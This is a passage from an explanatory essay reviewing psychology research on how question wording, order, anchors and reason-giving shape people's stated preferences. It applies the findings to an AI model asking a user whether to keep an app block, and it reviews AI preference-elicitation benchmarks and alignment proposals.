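The model also explains why people contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. If someone has six considerations for and four against, and draws a fresh sample of them each time, their answers to a neutral question on two occasions will match only 56% of the time. In a 1980 survey that interviewed the same people six months apart, between 45% and 55% gave the same answer to typical policy questions both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

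This picture is simplified, because real considerations differ in weight, and one of them (a sick friend, say) can outweigh all the rest. People also notice what a questioner chooses to mention. Schwarz argues that listeners assume a speaker's contributions are relevant, and he cites an experiment in which leading questions biased eyewitnesses' memories when the experimenter asked them, but not when a defendant's lawyer did. If the user trusts her assistant, she may also take a reminder of her earlier self, who set the block, as a hint about the right answer.

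### Asking people to stop and think

If she considered five reasons instead of three, she would answer "keep" 83% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, a much smaller gap. If she considered all ten, she would keep the block whatever the wording. The model is therefore a good argument for reflective questions, since anything that gets people to consider more of their reasons should make their answers more reliable.

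Zaller and Feldman tested whether prompting people to reflect makes their survey answers more consistent over time, and found no sign that it does. In a random half of their sample, interviewers read out each question and asked what came to mind about its main ideas before taking an answer. On job guarantees, for example, they asked about the government making sure everyone has a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. The prompts did not push people towards either side. People's answers in May and June agreed no better than in the other half of the sample, and among the least politically informed they agreed less. On job guarantees, the correlation between this group's two answers was 0.45 with the prompts and 0.68 without them.

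The comparison is not entirely fair. The ordinary questions let people say they had no interest in the issue, and 38% of the least informed gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the prompted version. Those who still answered the ordinary questions probably had firmer views to begin with. The prompts may also have led people to think more about arguments and less about their feelings, which Zaller and Feldman suggest would disrupt less informed people most.

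Among the best-informed respondents, the prompts made answers fit their general political outlook about twice as closely, which is what we would expect if thinking helped them complete a view from values they already held. But the prompts didn't make their answers clearly more stable a month later.

### A regularity in order effects

Wang and Busemeyer explain order effects with the mathematics of quantum physics, in which measuring one property can change the result of measuring another. In the simplest version of their model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length one on a page. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles, and one question's axes are rotated relative to the other's. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer, and this new position determines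 the chance of a yes to the next question.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two yes axes. Someone who has just said yes to question A then says yes to question B with probability $\cos^2\theta$. Someone who has just said no to A says no to B with the same probability, because the no axes are also $\theta$ apart. The chance of giving matching answers is therefore $\cos^2\theta$ whichever question comes first. Wang and Busemeyer prove that the two orders also match in more complicated versions of the model, and call this the *QQ equality*, for "quantum question":

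$$P(A_{\text{yes}}B_{\text{yes}}) + P(A_{\text{no}}B_{\text{no}}) = P(B_{\text{yes}}A_{\text{yes}}) + P(B_{\text{no}}A_{\text{no}})$$

Question order can change how many people say yes to each question, but under the equality, the total share giving the same answer to both must be the same whether people hear A or B first. The equality has no numbers that a researcher could adjust to fit the data. It tests whether answering the first question is the only thing that changes people's state before they reach the second.

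The Clinton and Gore poll closely fits the prediction that question order doesn't change the total share of people who give matching answers. Among people who answered yes or no about both men, asking about Gore first raised the share who called both honest from 49.0% to 56.2% and lowered the share who called neither honest from 28.9% to 21.3%. Together, these shares came to 77.9% with Clinton first and 77.5% with Gore first.

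The equality failed badly in a poll about whether two baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. When interviewers asked about Rose first, 66% of people gave the same answer for both players, compared with 81% when they asked about Jackson first. Interviewers had described each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so people learned something new between the two questions. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality shouldn't hold in that case.

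Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then tested the equality on 70 national surveys of between 651 and 3,006 people each, along with two laboratory experiments, and found strong support. Inside Science, a news service, reported that the equality held every time the two questions were asked back to back, but failed in a survey that put a third question between them. The large surveys matter because a sample passes this test when the difference between the two orders is too small to tell from chance, so small samples pass easily. One of the earlier laboratory experiments, with 224 people, for example, passed despite a difference of 7.6 points.

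The equality is good evidence of a regularity, but weaker evidence for the quantum explanation. Wang and Busemeyer show that models using ordinary probability don't generally satisfy it, though some do. In one such model, everyone has a private answer to each question, but a fixed share of people repeat their first answer to the second question. The repeaters' answers match in either order, and the proportion of everyone else whose answers match is the same in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. If a third of people were repeaters, Clinton would rise from 53% to 61% when he came second, and Gore would fall from 76% to 69%. The actual figures, among people who answered yes or no, were 59% and 67%.

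Repetition can't be the full explanation, because it only moves each figure towards the other. In 1996, Gallup asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. When the question came second, the share answering "many" or "almost all" rose from 42% to 54% for white people and from 46% to 56% for black people. The equality also holds in another rival model, in which people follow ordinary probability but make random errors when they recall examples. Wang doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

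### Whether strong attitudes move less

Schwarz proposes, based on order and wording effects, that attitudes are temporary constructions, which people put together each time from whatever comes to mind, and that psychologists could do without the idea of a stored attitude. Many people give the same answer year after year, but this doesn't prove that they retrieve it from memory. Schwarz argues that constructed answers will also be stable if the context stays the same, if the same thoughts come to mind in every context, or if different thoughts come to mind that support the same answer.

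Those who think attitudes are stored expect strong, well-rehearsed ones to change less with question order and wording. The evidence for this is poor if "strong" means that people care about the issue or feel sure about it. Schwarz quotes a 1992 review in which Jon Krosnick and Robert Abelson concluded that the idea that context affects weaker attitudes more "has clearly been disconfirmed".

People's answers seem to be more stable when their considerations about an issue agree with one another. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found in 1989 that question order shifted the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and called it very important. The shifts ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, and averaged 19. Other people's answers didn't shift at all. In Zaller and Feldman's survey, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer a month later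 about nine times in ten, compared with little more than half the time for people whose remarks were evenly split. However, only 25 cases were evenly split, and people made these remarks just after answering, so some may have been justifying their answers. The pattern was weaker when the remarks came first.

The two camps partly agree. Schwarz's account predicts that a new thought will matter less to someone who already has many others pointing the same way. He also concedes that people sometimes recall earlier judgements, since anyone can remember that a film was boring after forgetting what happened in it. Zaller later acknowledged that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

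Even if the user cares a great deal about her block, the assistant's wording could still affect her answer, and she might also feel torn about the block. If she remembers deciding three weeks ago that there would be no exceptions, even on nights like this one, she can answer from that memory, and the wording should matter much less.

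## Preferences formed while answering

When a person has no earlier decision to remember, she has to work out an answer on the spot. Experiments with gambles, computer keyboards and annoying noises suggest that people do this even for simple choices where they already have the facts they need.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average payoff. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

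Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. Yet 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. The students had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. Their choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted them and 3.06 when they didn't. The students therefore weren't just indifferent between the bets, and the strength of a preference didn't predict whether it would hold when they were asked for prices instead.

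Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the risk, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the odds matter more to them. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same pattern among 44 people playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they asked a higher price for the long shot 81% of the time (185 of 229).

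A person who keeps answering like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safer bet, then buys the safer bet from her for $4. She has lost $2 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The finding conflicts with economists' idea of a stable preference ranking. Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They offered stronger incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists were making people behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. The rest came from the change in method,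 mostly because people priced the long shot too high. In related work, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when cash was replaced with prizes such as cinema passes, which is consistent with the idea that naming a price draws attention to dollar amounts.

Slovic also describes an experiment that is closer to a question about values. Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare an improvement in air quality with a better computer, and 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air than for wanting a better computer. Asking "Do you stand behind this?" also invites an answer the person can justify, so it may favour whichever option is easier to defend.

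### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose to save 200 people for certain. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although it had the same outcome of 200 people saved and 400 dead.

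Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them to avoid a loss. Setting sampling error aside, at least half of people would choose differently under the two descriptions. This effect was among the ten that Klein and colleagues replicated consistently, though it was smaller than in the original study.

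Slovic concludes from results like these that people facing complex or unfamiliar choices build a preference as they answer, rather than reading it off a "master list". They may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options share. The way the question is asked affects which of these they do, so it helps to build the preference it is supposed to measure.

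Preference reversals alone don't prove that people form preferences while answering. When someone's choice and the price she sets disagree, at least one of them fails to match any stable ranking she has, but the other could still match it. Someone who believes in settled preferences could say that pricing is a bad way to measure them. That defense is harder to make for experiments in which everyone answers the same question by the same method and only an irrelevant number differs.

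### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is unrelated to the products' value. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something at that price. Students in the top fifth by digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. This effect, in which considering a number pulls a person's later answers towards it, is called *anchoring*.

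The students' prices were still orderly. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the cheaper one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could say yes or no. If she happens to say yes, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her, and she keeps her later answers consistent with the first.

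A simple formula shows why this is hard to detect. Let $v(x)$ be the price someone names for $x$, and suppose it has two parts:

$$v(x) = a \times r(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is how much $x$ is worth relative to other things, and $a$ is the overall scale, which depends on the arbitrary first number. If we compare two of her prices, $a$ cancels out:

$$\frac{v(x)}{v(y)} = \frac{r(x)}{r(y)}$$

We therefore can't tell whether $a$ was arbitrary by comparing her answers with one another. The researchers' second experiment fits this well. They played 132 people an unpleasant noise, asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents, then had them all name prices for hearing 10, 30 or 60 seconds of it. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, but the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same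 in both groups. Everyone had already heard the noise, so they weren't guessing what it was like, and the gap hadn't closed after nine rounds.

Another experiment seems to show a preference forming. Forty-four students heard three noises, and before pricing each one they said whether they would hear it again for a particular sum. Half considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and half considered the same sums in reverse. For the first noise, 55% of those offered 10 cents accepted, compared with 73% of those offered 90 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. By the third noise, the figures were 41% and 82%, so the students had become much more sensitive to the amount. But their prices still depended on the first sum they had considered. Although both groups had now considered all three sums, those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who began with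 90 cents asked for 63.

People can give consistent answers without having had a preference beforehand. Suppose the assistant asks the user whether ten minutes without the block would be enough, or instead asks whether two hours would be. If her answers follow the same pattern as these prices, she might settle on twenty minutes after the shorter suggestion and an hour after the longer one. Either way, she would probably ask for more time on a Saturday and less before an early meeting, so she would seem to have a settled preference. If she gave the same answer when asked again in other words, that might only show that she remembered her first answer.

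The arbitrary number affected the price people put on the noise, but not how annoying they ranked it among events such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They seem to have had a fairly stable view of how bad the noise was without knowing what that was worth in cents. Arbitrary numbers also affected answers that didn't involve money. When people had to choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar, they would put up with 82 seconds of noise on average if an earlier question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes.

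### Later evidence on anchoring

Attempts to repeat these experiments have found weaker effects or none. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only very weak effects on the prices of ordinary products, and none on the prices of lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

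The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 on a scale much like $d$, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. But it found weaker effects, or none, when the number was random. This suggests that people are often influenced by a number because they take it as a hint, which they have less reason to do with their own social security digits.

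That is not very reassuring for an assistant, because its suggestions aren't random. If it mentions ten minutes, the user may reasonably assume that ten minutes is sensible. The evidence on real stakes is mixed. The meta-analysis linked incentives to weaker anchoring, but incentives made no difference in a preregistered study of 1,968 people described in an earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*. Knowledge of the subject did make a difference in that study, which suggests that anchors matter most when people have little else to go on.

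### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove preference reversals, later argued that people have underlying preferences but have to discover them. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, first answers are often impulsive, and people find out what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences. It predicts that with enough experience, a person's choices will come to agree with the prices they set, and that people who start from different numbers will converge on the same ones.

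The first prediction has some support. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, a person who loses money whenever her answers conflict will learn to make them agree, whether or not she has discovered a preference she already had.

The other prediction is a better test, and Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on it. Fifty-three students bid against one another in small groups to be paid to hear the noise, after considering either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids converged within each group, but not between the groups that started from different numbers. For a minute of noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the low groups and $2.11 in the high ones. Anyone watching only one group might have thought its members were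 discovering what the noise was worth. Plott could reply that a 25-minute session isn't much practice, and that seeing other people's bids doesn't tell anyone whether their own was a mistake.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued instead in 2008 that people have *inherent preferences*, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across, such as a dish they haven't tasted. On this view, the way a question is asked has most influence when people have little experience of the options, and their dispositions should have more influence once they try them. Simonson would expect the stable rankings of the noise. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues go further in the other direction and question whether people always know if even a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

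If Simonson is right, the user might learn more from spending an evening without the block than from answering any question. But the user can be disposed to enjoy scrolling without endorsing it.

### AI systems that help people form preferences

Some AI researchers accept that people construct preferences, and want assistants to help them do it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants rely too much on clarifying questions, which are useless to a person who doesn't know enough to answer. Someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep she wants the lugs (the ridges on the sole) if she has never heard of them.

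CoPref, a model of users who form preferences while answering questions, divides features into three kinds. Users can answer questions about *search features*, such as price, straight away. For *experience features*, they need to see examples before they know what they like. For *credence features*, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, they need a technical explanation. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once in ten questions. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and 75% after asking for an explanation.

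CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, tests AI agents with simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences she has formed by then. Of the five frontier models that Saracay and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, getting the shopper to the right clothes 56% of the time. The best score on books was 20%. The main difficulty was learning the shopper's preferences rather than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to work them out in conversation.

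Newer models have since replaced all five. The replies from these five included many questions and examples, but none of the unprompted explanations that credence features require. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, the shoppers formed 61% of their possible preferences instead of 44%, and accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

CoPref is closer to Simonson's view than to Slovic's. Each simulated shopper has a target item $x^*$, and her preferred value for any feature $f$ is the target's value, $\phi_f(x^*)$. The conversation changes only $S_t$, the set of features she has an opinion about at turn $t$. Once she forms an opinion, it always matches the target and never changes. An agent can therefore fail to teach the shopper, but it can't give her a preference that conflicts with the target, so the benchmark can't penalise an agent for manufacturing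 a preference. The human study can't detect manufactured preferences either, because it counted any stated preference as a success and didn't check whether other examples would have led to a different one.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a system that works with real people's values. In its larger study, 21 people taught an AI system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched an agent gather apples on a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to others, and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. A language model then guessed which features they were basing their judgements on, suggested others they might consider, and asked whether these mattered and why. Participants could revise their earlier judgements before going on to the examples that were hardest for the model to classify. The model used the whole conversation to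 predict how each person would judge new cases.

It predicted their judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that used explained examples without the reflective dialogue. In a smaller study, where nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed whatever it did, the figures were 65% and 53%. These gains are useful, but they don't show that reflection uncovered what people already thought, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If the model suggested that picking up litter before apples was respectful, and a participant adopted the idea, its predictions would improve because her view had moved towards its suggestion. Interviews suggest that this sometimes happened, since several participants said the suggestions had led them to revise their definitions. The researchers could have separated the two explanations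 by collecting some labels before the dialogue and randomly varying which features the model suggested.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five constraints on AI systems to limit this kind of influence, since no system that interacts with people can avoid it altogether. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, leave her wishing that things had gone differently, change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

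The limit on changing preferences is the most relevant to reflective questions. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system's policy, $\pi$, with how they would develop under some baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and $d$ measures distance. The system must keep $\Delta(t)$ under a cap at every step and its sum over time under a second cap.

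The choice of baseline can determine whether a question is acceptable. In the imaginary experiment with 900 people, the reminder of their earlier selves lowered support for lifting the block by 15 percentage points, and the question about the present raised it by 15. Suppose the cap is 20 points. If each question is compared with asking nothing, both are acceptable. If they are compared with each other, neither is, because they are 30 points apart. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline open and suggests that it should depend on the setting. In education, for example, a possible standard is a human tutor. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

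### Teaching someone and steering them

A cap on influence also treats a good explanation and a clever nudge alike if they change a person's preferences by the same amount. But teaching someone enough to form a preference differs from giving her one, partly in whether another competent teacher would have led her to the same preference. A hiker with wide feet who learns that boots come in different widths will want a wide pair whoever explains it, because that preference depends on her feet. The same conversation could also steer her taste in colours, which may depend much more on which boots she happened to see first.

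Researchers could test whether a conversation teaches people something or creates their preferences by randomly varying the examples and explanations they receive. If people with similar needs end up wanting similar things whichever examples they see, they probably learned something from the conversation. The conversation probably created their preferences if those preferences vary with the examples.

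True information can also steer people, as the disease problem shows. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem for doctors, who are supposed to inform patients and then leave the decision to them. As Slovic reports, MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, and should do so consciously without dominating the patient. He gave no simple rules for this, but thought it would take more back-and-forth than the usual consent procedure.

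Suppose the assistant tells the user that her phone can let one friend's messages through while blocking everything else. She had no view on this because she didn't know it was possible, and now she wants it. She already wanted to hear from her friend and stay off the apps, and the assistant has taught her a way to do both. Suppose instead that it tells her, truthfully, that many people who lift a block early regret it, and she decides to leave the block on. It could just as truthfully have said that many people who set very strict blocks give up on them, and she might then have decided to lift the block.

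## Asking people for the reasons behind their values

Psychologists have found that giving reasons for a preference can change it, and that people who choose based on those reasons may like their choices less a few weeks later. So an assistant that only asks "Why does this matter to you?" might change what the user endorses, even though the question doesn't favor either answer and the assistant offers no facts or suggestions.

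### Jams and college courses

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams. According to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching version of the experiment, experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th for quality. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote why they had chosen their major.

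The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 among those who gave reasons. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some first analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched other students' evaluations of the courses less closely than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons drew attention to the wrong features, while rating everything made the courses seem more alike. If they are right, giving people a thorough checklist instead of asking them "why?" wouldn't solve the problem.

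The jam study has weaknesses. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that is too small a sample to show much. The MIT Press Reader also suggests that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons in case someone checked for consistency. That seems less likely because the experimenter threw the reasons away and the ratings were anonymous, but people can also want to look consistent to themselves.

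No other laboratory seems to have directly replicated the jam study, and the related claim that people choose better after distraction than after deliberation has weak support. In an early study of choices between imaginary cars, 60% of people picked the best car after being distracted with puzzles, compared with 25% after deliberating. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. Neither study asked people for their reasons, but the results make it risky to conclude from the jam study that thinking generally makes decisions worse.

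Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't a mistake. Someone who prefers the jam that experts ranked 32nd and goes on enjoying it has chosen well.

### Posters, three weeks later

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoided this problem by asking people about their own satisfaction. They showed 43 female undergraduates five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each student privately picked one to take home.

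In the control group, 20 of 21 students took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, a caller reached 40 of the students and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, with a $d$ of about 0.7, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

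At first, just before choosing, the students who gave reasons rated the poster they would pick at least as highly as the control group rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues also report that in several earlier studies, people who analysed their reasons were no less confident in their preferences than people who hadn't. An assistant therefore can't rely on a user's confidence to tell whether giving reasons has misled her.

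### Reasons that are easy to say

The proposed explanation goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Hixon and Swann (1993) thought that critics had qualified this claim but not dismissed it. When someone asks why we like something, we give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. These may not be what made us like it, and people can even give reasons for choices they never made.

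Wilson and colleagues add that people then adjust their attitude to fit the reasons they have given. They use the example of someone who likes a Monet but, when asked why, finds it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. The process is easier to see with numbers. Suppose her liking is a weighted sum of two impressions, the mood of the painting ($x_1 = 4$) and its colours and subject ($x_2 = -2$):

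$$L = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Normally the mood counts for much more, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and her liking is $2.8 - 0.6 = 2.2$. But mood is hard to describe, so she writes about the haystack instead. Afterward the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and her liking falls to $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$. She hasn't learned anything new about the painting or said anything false. If the weights return to normal once she stops thinking about her reasons, she will like the Monet again, but she will already have hung the cat poster on her wall.

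The students' written reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, even though students in the control group clearly disliked those posters. For the paintings, the figures were 1.59 and 1.20. The attitude implied by a student's reasons correlated 0.93 with her later ratings. The random assignment shows that writing reasons changed the ratings, which the correlation alone could not show, because students could also have written reasons to fit what they already felt.

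The claim that the students' original attitudes returned is less certain, because nobody asked them to rate all five posters again. The account implies that students who gave reasons but still took a painting should have been content. But they were less satisfied than control students who took one, though this comparison is hard to interpret because students chose their own posters.

Giving reasons seems to change people's attitudes less when they know the subject. Among students who had taken few art classes, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 out of 9, compared with 7.4 in the control group. Among students who had taken more, those who gave reasons rated them 6.5, compared with 6.3 in the control group. The difference between the two kinds of student could be due to chance, but an earlier study found the same pattern with political attitudes. In that study, people who knew little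 about politics gave conflicting reasons, and their attitudes changed.

This account gives less reason to trust reflection than Zaller and Feldman's model, in which people's answers become more reliable as they consider more of their reasons. Suppose again that the user has six reasons for keeping her app block and four against, but three of the six are hard to put into words. If she lists every reason she can, she will have three for keeping the block and four against, and she will ask to lift it. Thinking for longer won't help if she still can't put those three reasons into words. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which analysing reasons on four separate occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once.

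### Values that people have never had to defend

People don't need to justify their tastes in jam and posters, but we often expect them to be able to give reasons for their values. Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that people often can't. A truism, in their sense, is a belief that people widely share and rarely question. Someone who has always lived among people who think equality matters may never have needed an argument for it.

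If people already have arguments for a value, listing reasons should remind them of those arguments and leave the value's importance unchanged. If they don't, they have to find reasons on the spot, and their view of the value may shift to fit those reasons. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) gives some details of three experiments in which Maio and Olson tested this. In the first, 77 undergraduates rated values concerned with other people's welfare. Some then listed reasons why these values were or weren't important to them, while the control group listed reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. When everyone rated the values again, analysing reasons for the values had changed the ratings.

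In the second experiment, some of the 138 students received arguments supporting the values. Analysing reasons changed the ratings only of students who hadn't received these arguments. This is good evidence that the ratings change partly because people lack arguments for their values, although the arguments may also have suggested to students that the experimenters approved of these values.

In the third experiment, with 144 students, the effect held across a range of personality differences. Ratings made after analysing reasons were worse at predicting students' attitudes on related issues, but only among "high self-monitors", who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them.

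Russo and colleagues say that analysing reasons raised the importance of the values, while Maio and Olson say in their summary only that the values changed. If the ratings mostly rose, people who lacked arguments for their values didn't respond by caring less about them.

Other experiments suggest that reasons can strengthen a value. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had students write arguments about equality before reading an essay against it. Some students argued for equality, and others responded to arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded than students who had prepared no defence (effect size 0.57). In a second experiment, reading a list of 20 ready-made reasons also had a protective effect.

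Maio and Olson's hypothesis implies that giving reasons will change widely shared values more than values people are used to arguing about. These experiments don't test that, because the two from 2003 covered only equality and those from 1998 only values about other people's welfare.

Thinking about reasons can also affect behavior. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001), in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, found that people who had thought about their reasons regarding equality then behaved in a more egalitarian way in a game involving arbitrary groups. In a later paper, *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), people divided points more equally after giving reasons for equality in a typical case than in an unusual one. Asking a user "why?" could therefore have different effects depending on which case the conversation has just been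 about.

### How large the changes are and how long they last

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. All of them used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (not Schwarz, the survey researcher), which identifies ten basic values such as security, achievement and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

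The average effects ranged from small to medium. Most participants were female undergraduates. Few of the experiments simply asked for reasons, and others had people read persuasive essays, think about their own deaths or compare themselves with fictitious peers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which uses Schwartz's scale to study conversations with AI models, notes that even the tasks that asked for reasons named the values in question. An open question such as "Why does this matter to you?" could have a smaller or less predictable effect.

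Only two of the experiments checked whether the changes lasted. In one, by Arieli and colleagues, a 30-minute exercise raised the importance participants gave to caring for others, and the effect was still 0.43 after four weeks. But participants had read evidence about the benefits of helping people and written an essay to persuade others of them, so the exercise was much closer to persuasion than to asking people for their reasons. In the other, by Hirose, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values, and then rated the values as more important. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order.

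Even these modest effects may be overestimates. Russo and colleagues acknowledge possible publication bias, and nearly all of the 25 experiments reported a significant change. The review gives Arieli and colleagues' measurements of value change about a 70% chance of detecting the effect. If the other experiments had similar chances, seven or eight of the 25 should have found no significant change.

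### Whether the value had little behind it

Maio and Olson's results can be read as showing that analysing reasons exposes an existing weakness in people's support for a value. On this reading, people rated equality highly because everyone around them did, then reconsidered when they looked for reasons and found few. If so, the question helped them complete an endorsement, and the later rating is more trustworthy.

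Alternatively, people may have had a sound attitude that they couldn't put into words, and the question replaced it with a worse one that they could express. Someone whose friend once lied to her may value honesty for good reason without having an argument for it. When asked why, she might write that honesty is good because liars get caught, then lower her rating of honesty because many don't.

Maio and Olson's second experiment fits both readings, because the supplied arguments could have prevented change either by giving people reasons they lacked or by giving them words for what they already felt. The third experiment is more useful. If analysing reasons generally replaced good attitudes with bad ones, the new ratings should have predicted related attitudes less well for everyone, but this happened only for high self-monitors. Perhaps those students listed the reasons that would sound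 best to others.

The most informative test would be to ask people again a month later. If their old ratings returned, as the old feelings about the posters apparently did, this would suggest that analysing reasons had displaced them only temporarily. Neither of the two follow-ups in Russo and colleagues' review came from Maio and Olson's experiments. For now, the second reading is better supported for tastes, but the first is at least as plausible for widely shared values.

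### When an assistant asks "why?"

The user's block is partly a matter of taste and partly one of principle. Suppose the assistant asks why the block matters to her, and she says it helps her get more work done. That answer is easy to give and sounds sensible, but she has finished her work for the day, so by her own account she has no reason to keep the block on tonight. She actually set it because of a flat, restless feeling after an hour of scrolling, which she has never tried to describe. She lifts the block, sounding quite sure, and has the feeling again by midnight.

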